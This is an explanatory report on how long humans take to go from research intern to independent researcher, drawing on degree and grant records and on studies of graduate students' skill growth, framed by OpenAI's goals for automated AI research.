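# How long people take to grow from research intern to competent researcher, and what that says about judging AI research ability

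## What counts as an intern, a competent researcher and the time between them

In October 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced two goals for automating its own research: an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and an AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months later. On 6 September 2026 the company said it had met the first. Both goals are named after stages of a human career. Most people think of an intern as somebody who may become a full colleague after some years, so the word suggests future progress as well as a current level of ability. There is evidence on how long people take to go from intern to researcher, but the answer depends heavily on what the two words mean.

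### OpenAI's two goals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the goals in a livestream with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said only that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and "a legitimate AI researcher" by the second.

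OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the term as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". Someone else has therefore already defined the task and directs the work. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may receive, and it covers only some tasks of that length, not necessarily most. The "few days" refer to how long the job would take a skilled person, not to how long the system takes or how many years a person trains before being able to do such a job.

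OpenAI has defined the later system less precisely. Altman said in the livestream that he would rather aim for an automated researcher and "define what that means" than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki plans a fully autonomous system that runs independent research projects. In March 2026 The Decoder described it as a set of AI agents that could together tackle complex problems independently in fields such as mathematics and physics. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that they expected AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. The September announcement describes a researcher that works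 "under human supervision". Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

The emphasis shifts from autonomy in the earlier accounts to supervision in the later ones. The plan itself may have changed less, since human research leaders also answer to somebody. The shift still matters for comparisons with people, because a system that takes a project from question to conclusion resembles a researcher well into their career, while one that does a large share of the work beside human colleagues could resemble a very productive junior.

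### Who does what in research

The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. OpenAI uses these phases to sort what its agents do. Research in other sciences has much the same phases. Career stages differ mainly in which phases a person can handle alone.

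A research intern joins a laboratory or company for a short time, often a summer, and does tasks that someone else chooses, specifies and checks. Much of the work is hands-on, such as cleaning a dataset, reproducing a published result or repeating one experiment under twenty settings. Interns vary widely in experience. University laboratories take undergraduates who have never run an experiment, and AI companies often take doctoral students who have already published.

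A doctoral student spends several years on original research under an adviser and writes it up as a dissertation, which examiners judge. The adviser often supplies the research question at the start, but the student should be able to come up with one by the end. There is no common test for this ability. *Competency-based assessment for the training of PhD students and early-career scientists* (Verderame, Freedman and colleagues, 2018) points out that US accrediting bodies set no standard for the PhD, and that research advisers make the judgement.

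A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, has a doctorate and holds a temporary post in someone else's group, usually running projects that fit the group's programme and often helping to supervise its students. An independent researcher is responsible for a whole line of research. In a university this is typically the head of a group, who raises money, picks the questions and hires people. In a company it may be a senior scientist with no group and sometimes no doctorate. Job titles are a particularly poor guide in companies. OpenAI, for example, counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher" in its usage statistics, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

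### Competence as the supervision someone needs

Job titles vary so much between countries and employers that the amount of supervision a person needs is a better measure. A senior colleague supervises by specifying the task, guiding the work, checking the result and fixing any mistakes, all of which take time.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new filter on its training data makes a language model worse at arithmetic. An intern gets two models to compare, a test to use and a date to report back. A doctoral student late in training gets only the question and designs the comparison. A competent researcher may have raised the question. Halfway through the experiment, the researcher notices that the filter also shrank the dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data, and redesigns it. At the end, the researcher can tell the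 laboratory whether the answer is reliable enough to act on.

If the supervisor catches the shrunken dataset for the intern, all three may hand in the same graph. Competence is therefore hard to judge from finished work, because the adviser may have chosen the question, designed the study and fixed what went wrong in a good paper with a student's name on it. A competent, or independent, researcher is someone who can choose a worthwhile question, carry out the work and judge the result without needing someone else to correct them. Choosing the question takes what researchers call taste, the skill of judging what is worth pursuing before the outcome is known.

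Under this definition, a competent researcher can still take advice. Senior scientists constantly ask each other for comments, and the test is whether the project would have gone wrong without those comments. Working without a supervisor is also weak evidence of competence, because a neglected student may need a lot of supervision and get very little. The ideal measure would be how much supervision a person needs to reach a given standard of work, but nobody observes that directly. People can record how often a supervisor stepped in, but this also depends on the supervisor's patience and how much is at stake.

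The same measure applies to AI systems, at least for single tasks. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Citing OpenAI's November figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

The size of a task is separate from the supervision it takes, and OpenAI's definition of the intern combines a junior's level of supervision with a fairly senior person's task. Human interns seldom fit that combination, because a job that takes a skilled researcher three days can take an intern weeks. When The Information asked in July 2026 about progress towards the automated intern, the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most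 tasks. He was judging the work delivered, but employers also take on interns to train them and to try out future colleagues.

### Two scales for the stages in between

In the 1980s the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, described five levels that adults pass through as they acquire a skill. A novice follows rules rigidly. An advanced beginner starts to take the situation into account, and a competent person acts deliberately from long-term goals and plans. A proficient person sees the situation as a whole. An expert understands it intuitively and focuses immediately on what matters most.

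Verderame and colleagues, who ran graduate and postdoctoral programmes at four US institutions, fitted these levels to scientific training. Each of the four first listed what a scientist must be able to do. They merged the lists into ten core competencies, such as critical thinking and experimental skills, and split those into 44 narrower ones. For each narrow competency, they described behaviour that an adviser could observe at five stages, from beginning PhD student to established professional. The adviser reads through the stages in order and stops at the last behaviour that the trainee shows consistently.

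The scheme rates each skill separately instead of giving a single grade. Critical thinking alone has separate rows for recognising important questions, designing a single experiment, interpreting data and designing a research programme. A student can therefore be advanced at designing experiments while still a beginner at picking questions. The designers based the scheme on their experience and had not tested it when they published it.

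The European Commission has a coarser scale, which it published in 2011 and meant for companies as well as universities. R1, the "first stage researcher", works under supervision, up to the point of the doctorate. R2, the "recognised researcher", has a doctorate or equivalent experience but is not yet fully independent. R3, "established", has developed independence, and R4, "leading", leads a field or research area. The two scales line up only roughly:

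| Stage of training | Dreyfus level | Designing a single experiment (Verderame and colleagues) | Closest European profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning PhD student | Novice | Follows protocols, asks for help, can explain why controls matter | R1 |
| Advanced PhD student | Advanced beginner | Plans the protocol, chooses methods and controls, troubleshoots | R1 |
| PhD graduate | Competent | Designs and runs experiments independently, predicts the range of outcomes | R2 |
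| Early-career scientist | Proficient | Does this consistently, works out next steps, critiques others' experiments | R2, moving to R3 |
| Science professional | Expert | Teaches experimental design and guides others | R3 or R4 |

In the middle row, Verderame and colleagues expect a new PhD graduate to design and run experiments independently, while the Commission classes the same person as not yet fully independent. Both can be right, because the milestone concerns one experiment and the European profile concerns a research career. A new graduate may design a sound experiment alone and still rely on a group leader for the question behind it. If competence includes choosing the question, many people probably reach it between R2 and R3, and some before they have the degree.

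Neither scale has a level for interns. An undergraduate on a first placement is a novice or less, while a doctoral student spending the summer at an AI company may be an advanced beginner or better. The scales also don't specify how long it takes to reach each level. Verderame and colleagues think their approach suits doctoral training because that training has no end date set in advance.

### Four durations

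People who say how long it takes to become a researcher, or a productive engineer, can mean at least four different things.

*Time to a first useful contribution* is how long a newcomer takes to deliver something that colleagues use. Strictly, the contribution should also be worth more than the supervision it required, which early contributions often are not.

*Time to match colleagues on a familiar project* is how long a newcomer takes to produce about as much as established people doing the same work. Employers call this ramp-up time. Much of what the newcomer learns is specific to the workplace (where the data is stored, which tests break, whom to ask), so even an experienced person needs some ramp-up time after changing jobs.

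*Time to run a project alone* is the time until a person can take a project from question to conclusion without anyone correcting their course. This is the measure that corresponds to becoming a competent researcher.

*Time to direct others* runs until a person can choose and specify work for several people, spot when it is going wrong and correct it. Some excellent researchers never reach this point, or never want to.

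An invented student, Hanna, shows how far apart these can be. She joins a machine-learning laboratory for a summer as an undergraduate. In her third week she repairs a script that had been dropping one example in fifty, and everyone in the group uses the repaired version. She stays on part-time, and after nine months she runs experiments on that codebase about as quickly as the doctoral students. She then starts a doctorate in another group, on another topic, and is slow again for half a year. Her adviser picks her first project. On the next one she spends four months chasing an effect before her adviser finds the bug that caused it. The project after that is her own idea. She drops an unpromising branch of it early, recognises that the main result is weaker than she had hoped, and finishes without needing to be rescued, five years after that first summer. She gets her degree a year or so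 later. As a postdoc she supervises one student badly, by rewriting all his code, and then supervises two more well, which brings the total to eight years.

Hanna's four durations are three weeks, nine months, five years and eight years. The numbers are made up, but nothing in the story is unusual. A manager who had her work on the first codebase in mind could fairly say she was up to speed within a year. Her university would date the milestone to about six years, when she got the degree. By the definition of competence above, she took five years, though nobody could have been sure until the project ended, and she may have been able to run one some time earlier.

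The starting point also affects the count. Her five years include the months she spent as an intern and assistant before her doctorate, so counting from the start of the doctorate gives a little over four. People who enter an AI company as interns midway through a PhD already have even more training, and a short time from internship to independence may reflect that.

No single kind of record covers all four durations. University and employment records contain the dates of degrees, postdocs and first independent posts. These dates help estimate how long people take to become able to run a project alone or direct others, but they also depend on vacancies and funding. Repeated tests can show whether a trainee's skills grow from year to year, but an hour-long test cannot include a year-long project. Software companies' data on new hires mostly cover the time to a first contribution and the time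 to catch up with colleagues. Organisers of short research fellowships can observe a first contribution, but have to infer the other durations from the jobs their fellows get later. Supervisors can describe what stops a productive junior from running a project alone, but usually from memory and without dates.

Most direct comparisons of AI systems with people use tasks that take hours or days and that somebody else has specified. They are therefore much better evidence of whether an AI system can make useful contributions or match colleagues than of whether it can run a project alone. AI companies can use their own logs to count how often staff step in to help an agent, which roughly measures supervision, but only for one task at a time.

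## Career records: how long degrees, postdocs and first independent posts take

Records of degrees, posts and grants cover far more people than any other evidence on how long it takes to become a researcher. But they show when an institution made a decision, and the person may have been ready years earlier or may still not be ready.

### The doctorate

People who earned a research doctorate at a US university in 2024 finished a median of 8.6 years after their bachelor's degree, 7.3 years after starting graduate school and 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme. In computer and information sciences, the three medians were 8.2, 7.0 and 5.6 years. These figures come from *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency that surveys everyone who earns a research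 doctorate at a US university.

The time from bachelor's degree to doctorate includes a lot besides training. New doctorate holders in education had graduated from college 15.6 years earlier, and those in the physical sciences 6.7 years earlier, yet both groups spent about five and a half years in their programmes. Presumably many of the first group had worked as teachers in between. Time in the programme varies little between fields, from 5.0 years in business to 6.8 in the humanities and arts. Such different subjects seem unlikely to take so nearly the same time to learn, so funding and custom probably have a large effect on programme length.

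### Postdocs

Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, reconstructed the careers of 135,599 people with US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Of those who graduated between 2000 and 2013, 40% went on to a postdoc, up from 29% of the 1960–1980 graduates. People who take postdocs spend an average of 2.7 years in them. Cheng calculates that doctoral graduates now train for an average of 9.1 years, including graduate school, before their first permanent job, but this average includes the majority who never take a postdoc. Those who do take one train for almost eleven years, with eight in graduate school and 2.7 as a postdoc.

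Cheng's data leave out scientists who came to the US after earning their doctorates abroad, and visa rules often keep these people in postdocs longer. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* gives a mean of 4.1 years for life-science postdocs in 2015, up from less than three years in 1970.

Postdocs learn on the job, but some are also waiting for a better position. Scientists who leave academic research rarely come back, so a postdoc keeps an academic career possible. Among the 2000–2013 graduates, 18% of postdocs moved on to a tenure-track job (the usual route to a permanent professorship), compared with 22% of people straight out of graduate school. Each extra postdoc year was also associated with about $3,700 less in average annual earnings over a thirty-year career. If postdocs were learning much that employers value, their pay would probably catch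 up.

Pay is a crude measure of research skill, however. Of the postdocs who got tenure-track jobs, 51% got them at the most research-intensive universities, compared with 30% of those who came directly from graduate school. Cheng thinks the postdocs may have held out for jobs with more research, but they may also have become better researchers.

### The first major grant

In US biomedicine, the usual mark of independence is a first R01, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant that typically supports a scientist's own research programme for five years. PhDs who won their first R01 or an equivalent grant in the 2025 budget year had a median age of 41, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026). With physicians included, the median was 42. The average age for PhDs rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers'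 Publication and Citation Patterns*. It then levelled off and was 42.1 in 2025, though NIH has changed which grants it counts.

In *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*, Antman, Gorelik and colleagues found that the median gap between the PhD and the first R01 at this part of NIH doubled from six years in 1990 to twelve in 2016, while the age at PhD hardly changed. They trace about two thirds of the increase to the years before the first application, when scientists were doing postdocs, looking for jobs and setting up laboratories. The remaining third came between the first application and the first award. All age groups succeeded at similar rates in any given year, so reviewers don't seem to have judged young applicants less favourably. Young scientists had become a smaller share of the applicants, partly because they were later in reaching the posts they needed in order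 to apply.

The budget also affects how many people win a first grant. NIH funded 21.3% of applications for research projects in 2023 and 13.0% in 2025 (NIH, 2026). Over the same two years, the number of first-time winners of R01-type grants fell by 30%, from 2,465 to 1,735. That fall doesn't mean that 30% fewer people had learned to do independent research.

### Adding up the stages

A biomedical researcher who finishes college at 22 and moves at the typical pace wins a first major grant about 19 years later. The table combines medians and averages from different groups, so the ages are approximate. The age at the first faculty post is also an old figure, from the virologist Jeang's 2007 editorial, *The young, not-so-young, and the 2007 Retrovirology Prize*.

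| Stage | Years | Age at the end | Training or waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between college and graduate school | 1.5 | 23–24 | Neither, for most people |
| Graduate school, up to the PhD | 6.5 | 30 | Training |
| Postdocs and other temporary posts | 8 | 38 | Both, in unknown proportions |
| First faculty post to first R01 | 3 | 41 | Mostly setting up a laboratory and seeking money |

About a third of the 19 years is clearly training. In the last three, the person already runs a university laboratory, though Jeang put that stage at nearer five years. The eight years in the middle are hard to divide. The average postdoc lasts only three or four years, so many people who eventually get a faculty post must do more than one or take another temporary job.

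Computer scientists have often skipped those eight years. Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011), in *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, report that in 2006 only 1.7% of computer science doctorate holders in universities were postdocs. That may be changing. NCSES found that among new computer science PhDs with definite plans, the share heading for a postdoc rose by at least six percentage points in 2024. Still, someone who goes directly from a PhD at 30 to a post where they set their own research agenda gets there eight years before the biologist in the table. This is probably because computer science has had more jobs for new PhDs and its projects need less equipment and money, not because the subject takes eight fewer years to learn.

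### Countries with shorter doctorates

In 2005 European education ministers described three to four years of full-time work as normal for a doctorate. The US median is 5.7 years. Most of the gap comes from when each system starts counting. European doctoral students usually arrive with a master's degree, which takes another year or two, whereas many Americans start straight after college. NCSES also counts the time spent on a master's if the student took it in the same field at the same university. Adding the master's brings the European total to four to six years, a range that includes the US median.

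If Europeans save any time, they may lose it later. Jeang reports that German scientists won their first independent grant at an average age of 41, compared with 42 for Americans.

American laboratories also hire people with short foreign doctorates as postdocs. *Postdocs’ advice on pursuing a research career in academia* surveyed 994 postdocs, 44% of them international, who had taken an average of 4.6 years to earn their PhDs. Laboratories evidently consider a shorter degree good enough preparation, at least for the people they choose. But they may choose the strongest foreign graduates, who would have done well after any length of training. That would be a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted or stayed rather than by the training.

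### People who skip a stage

Selection is also the main difficulty in judging what happens to people who skip the postdoc. Since 2011, NIH's Early Independence Award has let a few new graduates go directly from their degree to running a laboratory. *Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared the first 39 holders with 117 scientists who had won a first R01 of similar size and length in the same years. Among survey respondents, median research experience after the degree was less than one year for the award holders and eight years for the R01 winners.

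The two groups then did about equally well. Later, 44% of the award holders won an R01, and 43% of the comparison group won another. Both groups took about the same time to publish a first paper from their grants, and the award holders' papers were cited more. The award holders' clearest weakness was in management, where fewer of them felt they had been prepared to supervise technical staff.

One explanation is that postdocs do little for anyone's research ability. Another is that they help most people a great deal, and NIH picked the few who didn't need one. NIH is certainly selective. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it makes about ten awards a year, allows each institution only two candidates, and funds a fifth of applications. Tinkle and colleagues also searched for comparable young scientists on private fellowships and found 17, of whom 14 already held the NIH award, so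 funders seem to be choosing from the same small pool.

Tinkle and colleagues point out that a prestigious award can bring recognition and further money, and that many graduates who never got the chance might have coped just as well. With only 39 award holders, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of ten or fifteen percentage points in later grants. Following the applicants who narrowly missed the award would be more informative.

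David Baltimore, who started a similar scheme at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, said in *An interview with Nobel Laureate David Baltimore, PhD* that "people could handle independence much earlier than we give them the opportunity". His fellows were also particularly promising students, so their success doesn't show whether other people could handle independence as early.

A doctorate isn't necessary to become a competent AI researcher. Alec Radford, lead author on the 2018 paper about OpenAI's first GPT model, doesn't have one, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish the study of how neural networks work internally, has no university degree. It is hard to say how long people usually take without a doctorate, because nobody counts those who tried the same route and gave up. There is also no obvious date to count from, since somebody who has been programming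 since the age of twelve has had years of relevant practice before any company hires them.

### The ten-year rule

The psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase wrote in *Skill in Chess* (1973) that they knew of no one who had become a grandmaster in less than about ten years of intense involvement with the game. Anders Ericsson and colleagues extended the idea in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993). They asked violin students in Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone since childhood. By age 18, the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours and the future music teachers about 3,400. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, and that reaching an international level takes at least ten years.

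Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014) and found a much weaker relationship between practice and performance. Practice explained about a quarter of the variation between people in games, about a fifth in music and sports, 4 or 5% in education, and 1% or less in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted activities other than deliberate practice, by which he meant exercises designed to fix a particular weakness. Even so, the result for professions gives little reason to infer a researcher's skill from years of service.

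The low percentages don't refute the ten-year minimum. If everyone in a sample has practised for ten years, practice can't explain any of the differences between them, even if none of them could have reached their level without it. A better test is to compare how long individuals took to reach the same level. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (2007), by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, reports that the quickest player to become a master needed about 3,000 hours of practice and the slowest more than 23,000.

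The rule concerns world-class performers. A competent researcher only has to be able to run a sound project alone, which is far easier than becoming a grandmaster. Ericsson and colleagues did have some evidence from science, a 1936 comparison by Evelyn Raskin that included 120 eminent nineteenth-century scientists. On average, these scientists published their first work at about 25 and their greatest at about 35. Later work on publication records suggests an explanation for this gap other than ten years of growing skill.

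### When the best work comes

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, put the papers of each of 2,887 physicists in order of publication and looked for the physicist's most cited one. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. Physicists publish more in some years than in others, so the most cited paper still tends to fall in a productive period.

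In their model, the citations a paper collects in its first ten years equal *Q* × *p*. *Q* differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a career, while *p* is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everybody. A scientist who publishes steadily for twenty years and never improves will, on average, produce their best paper about ten years after their first, so Raskin's ten-year gap could appear without any growth in skill.

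Researchers may keep learning after their first paper even if their citations stay level, because the adviser could be contributing less to each paper as the student improves. Sinatra and colleagues also studied people with long publishing careers, which leaves out anyone who never became good enough to stay.

Nobel prizes raise the same difficulty. Matthews and colleagues found that 57% of 96 laureates in biomedical fields had published their winning work at a younger age than that year's average first-time NIH grantee. Carol Greider was about 24, and still a doctoral student, when she began publishing hers. Her adviser, Elizabeth Blackburn, held the grant that paid for the work and later shared the prize with her. Greider was clearly capable of outstanding research at 24, but the publication date doesn't show how she would have done without an adviser.

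Employment contracts also affect when people do their most influential work. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics for the five years before and after they got tenure, a permanent post. Their most cited papers tended to come before tenure, whereas those of comparison groups outside the tenure system came at random points. The tenured academics' publication rates climbed until about the year before the decision, whether tenure came six or fourteen years after the PhD. Skill is unlikely to follow each person's promotion timetable so closely, so the peak in publication rates probably has more to do with pressure to publish before the decision.

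### More to learn before starting

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the tenure study, proposes that careers start later because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams. Jones found signs of both in US patent records. Inventors' age at first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, while they became more specialised and their teams grew.

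The argument is plausible over a century but explains recent figures less well. Scientific knowledge has kept growing since the 1990s, yet the median time from a bachelor's degree to a US doctorate fell from 10.8 years in 1994 to 8.6 in 2024. The age at which researchers get their first NIH grant has barely changed in twenty years. Perhaps students now specialise enough to offset the extra material. If so, a new PhD may be able to work independently in a narrower area than a predecessor who trained for just as long.

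### Estimating when skill arrives

The date someone reaches an independent post is a rough upper limit on when they became able to run a project alone. It is only rough because hiring committees make mistakes. A lower limit is harder to find, since few institutions let anyone try earlier. We can also learn very little from the records about the skill of people who leave. *From goal to outcome* followed 654 biomedical PhDs and found only 24% in tenure-track posts ten years after graduation. The others must include many people who could run a project but preferred to do something else.

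A biologist who stays in research probably becomes competent between the end of the doctorate and the first faculty post, about 6 to 15 years after starting graduate school. The Early Independence Award holders show that some people are ready by the end of the doctorate. In computer science, where many people have gone straight from the PhD to a research post, the upper limit is much closer to the end of the doctorate. Counting from an undergraduate laboratory internship adds a year or two, while counting from an internship at an AI company halfway through the doctorate subtracts about three. Career dates can't narrow the range much further. Doing so requires testing the same people's skills repeatedly during training, as some researchers have done with doctoral students.

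## Tests of research skill repeated over years of training

Few researchers have tested the same graduate students' skills repeatedly during training. Most of the evidence comes from David Feldon, an education researcher at Utah State University, and various colleagues. They collect research writing that each student has produced alone, and raters mark it without knowing who wrote it.

Students improve slowly on these tests. In the largest study, biology doctoral students scored on average only about a quarter of a level higher in their fourth year than in their first, on a scale from 0 to 3. The tests probably miss some of what the students had learned.

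### How the marking works

The student hands in a research proposal, a draft paper or an exam answer that sets out a possible study. At least two raters with research training score it using a rubric, a written guide that lets different people mark work on the same scale. Each rater marks each skill as not evident (0), novice (1), intermediate (2) or proficient (3). One document gets ten or more scores, for skills such as using earlier literature, framing a testable hypothesis and recognising the study's limitations.

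Suppose a student proposes to test whether a drug slows the growth of cells. A proposal with no untreated cells for comparison would score 0 for controls. One that includes untreated cells but doesn't explain what they rule out would probably score 1. To earn a 3, the student might add cells that receive only the liquid the drug is dissolved in, and explain how many repeats the experiment needs and why.

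A document with a single author has no sentences by an adviser or co-author, unlike a published paper. The raters also agree well. In the largest study, their agreement on each skill ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Careless marking is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though raters can agree perfectly about a document that is weak evidence of its author's ability.

### One year of graduate school

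In *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues (2013) scored proposals by 100 graduate students in science, engineering and mathematics at three US universities. The 55 doctoral and 45 master's students were mostly in their first or second year. Each student chose a topic, wrote a proposal in the autumn and revised it in the spring. The students knew the marking criteria in advance and could get the usual help, as long as nobody else wrote any of the text.

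The researchers split the students by how much research they had done before the study. Fifty-one had two semesters or less, and 49 had more. In the autumn, the less experienced group averaged no higher than novice level on any skill. The more experienced group averaged intermediate level on two skills, placing the study in context and using the literature. The table shows where the groups differed and where each improved. The *p* values give the probability of seeing a change at least that large if nothing had really changed.

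| Skill | Experienced group ahead in autumn? | Less experienced group improved by spring? | Experienced group improved by spring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the study in context | Yes | Yes (*p* = 0.009) | No |
| Using the literature | Yes | Yes (*p* = 0.002) | No |
| Framing testable hypotheses | Yes | Yes (*p* = 0.026) | No |
| Presenting data | Yes | No | No |
| Analysing data | No | Yes (*p* = 0.003) | Yes (*p* = 0.020) |
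| Drawing conclusions from data | No | No | Yes (*p* = 0.047) |
| Experimental design, validity, choice of data, limitations | No | No | No |

By spring, the less experienced students had reached about the level at which the others had started the year. Timmerman and colleagues infer that students typically first learn to use the literature, explain why a question matters and turn it into a hypothesis, and later learn to analyse data and draw sound conclusions. Choosing the right data, presenting it well and thinking of alternative explanations seem to come later still, since these skills barely improved during the year.

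Individual proposals mostly fit this order. Students tended to score higher on context and literature than on other skills, and lower on data analysis, conclusions and limitations. Experimental design is harder to place because it was often among a student's best scores, yet it didn't improve over the year and the experienced group was no better at it.

The evidence for the order is suggestive at best. Testing ten skills in two groups makes twenty comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance, and the gain in drawing conclusions is the weakest of the six. The spring proposals were also second drafts, so some of the improvement may come from revising the same document. The later part of the order depends on comparing two different sets of students rather than following the same students through all the stages.

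### Four years of a biology doctorate

Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, followed students for longer. They recruited 336 people who started PhDs in the biological sciences at 53 US universities in autumn 2014, and asked each for a new piece of sole-authored writing every year for four years. The analysis covers the 297 who supplied enough data. Raters scored the writing on twelve skills, much the same as those in the earlier study.

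A statistical model sorted each year's students into low, medium and high scorers. Between the first and fourth years, the average score rose by 0.096 in the low group, 0.283 in the medium group and 0.522 in the high group. The largest gain is only about half the distance from novice to intermediate.

However, the model sorted the students into new groups each year, so these figures don't follow the same three sets of people over time. The high group contained 21% of students in the third year and only 9% in the fourth, and a smaller top group will usually have a higher average. The low group shrank from 63% of students to 38% in the second year, then grew back to 56% by the fourth.

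Feldon and colleagues also counted "positive" moves, meaning that a student rose to a higher group or stayed in the top one. The share of students making a positive move fell from 37% between the first and second years to 24% between the second and third, and 7% between the third and fourth. But the score that put a student in the top group changed from year to year, so this decline may overstate how much learning slowed. As the top group's average rose, a student could write equally good proposals two years in a row and still drop out of it.

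A second analysis avoids this problem because it groups students by the whole path of their scores over the four years. Of these students, 35.4% improved steadily, 13.1% got worse and then better, and 51.5% had flat or slightly falling scores. The published paper lists 75 steady improvers, which must be a misprint, because 35.4% of 297 is 105, and subtracting the other two groups from 297 also leaves 105.

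It is hard to believe that half of all biology students learn nothing about research in four years. The scores for separate skills suggest part of the explanation. Kang, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge tracing*, report them for the 84 students who submitted writing in every year:

| Skill | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
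| Placing the study in context | 1.90 | 2.03 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Using the literature | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| Framing testable hypotheses | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Experimental design | 1.92 | 2.10 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Controls and replication | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Choosing data to analyse | 0.78 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| Analysing data | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Presenting results | 0.39 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
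| Drawing conclusions | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Average of all twelve skills | 1.19 | 1.44 | 1.34 | 1.44 |

Four data-handling skills (choosing, analysing and presenting data, and drawing conclusions from it) account for about 86% of the total improvement. Scores on the other eight skills, including three that the table leaves out, rose by an average of only 0.05 points. In the fourth year, the average student was still below intermediate level on all twelve.

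Changes in what students were writing probably explain much of this. A first-year student seldom has results, so tends to submit a proposal with little data analysis to mark. A fourth-year student may submit a draft paper full of results. Scores for data skills would then rise even if the student had been able to analyse data all along. The type of document may also explain why scores for hypotheses, controls and experimental design all peaked in the second year, when many US biology students write a detailed proposal for a qualifying exam. Students are unlikely to have lost these skills a year later. Kang and colleagues accept that the type of document could have affected their results.

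This objection applies less to the one-year study, because those students revised the same proposal. Both of its groups still got better at data analysis. The experienced group did not improve further in context and literature, and the biologists scored slightly lower on both skills at the end of their fourth year than in their first. Results from a larger group of students therefore give some support to the order Timmerman and colleagues proposed, even if the size of the later gains is doubtful.

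### Students who stopped sending work

About 232 of the 336 biology students submitted writing in the first year, and about 146 did in the fourth. Some had left their doctorates, after which the researchers stopped following them, but many others had stopped sending work. *Social predictors of doctoral student mental health and well-being* (Zhang, Litson and Feldon, 2022) reports that 206 students answered a questionnaire in the fifth year, so at least 60 people who were still taking part had sent no writing the year before.

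The fourth-year scores come from fewer than half of the students who started. Feldon and colleagues tested for patterns in the missing data and found nothing significant, but such a test can't show whether the missing documents would have been worse than the ones that arrived. If struggling students were the ones who sent nothing, the later averages are too high and true progress was even slower. But the most productive students may also have been too busy to write something for a study that paid $400 a year, which would make the averages too low.

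### Who improves, and who helps them

The same team had earlier looked at whether weaker students catch up, in *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2016). They compared 36 students who started the year with high scores and 39 who started with low ones, leaving out 20 in between. The students came from three eastern US universities, and the sample probably overlaps with the 2013 study's. After adjusting for autumn scores, the team found that the strong starters were ahead in spring on all ten skills, by 0.54 to 1.01 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. They interpret this as cumulative advantage, in which a small early lead brings better opportunities and so grows. Strong starters also more often described advisers who expected them to work independently.

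But the adjustment can produce this result even when the gap hasn't changed. Suppose strong starters average 2 and weak starters 1, in both autumn and spring. Single scores are noisy, so within each group, a student who scores a point higher than another in autumn might be only half a point ahead in spring. The adjustment would then predict a half-point gap between the groups in spring. The actual gap is still one point, so the extra half point looks like a growing advantage. The study is good evidence that strong starters stay ahead, but it doesn't establish that they pull further ahead. The rising average of the high group in the four-year study doesn't establish this either, because the group's membership kept changing.

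Feldon and colleagues ran the four-year study mainly to find out which features of a laboratory go with faster progress. They asked students in their second year which people took part in laboratory activities, from discussing new ideas to interpreting data. Students who said that postdocs joined in laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of being steady improvers. Discussions that included senior doctoral students also went with more positive moves between the third and fourth years. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference by itself, and neither did anything the students reported about their advisers.

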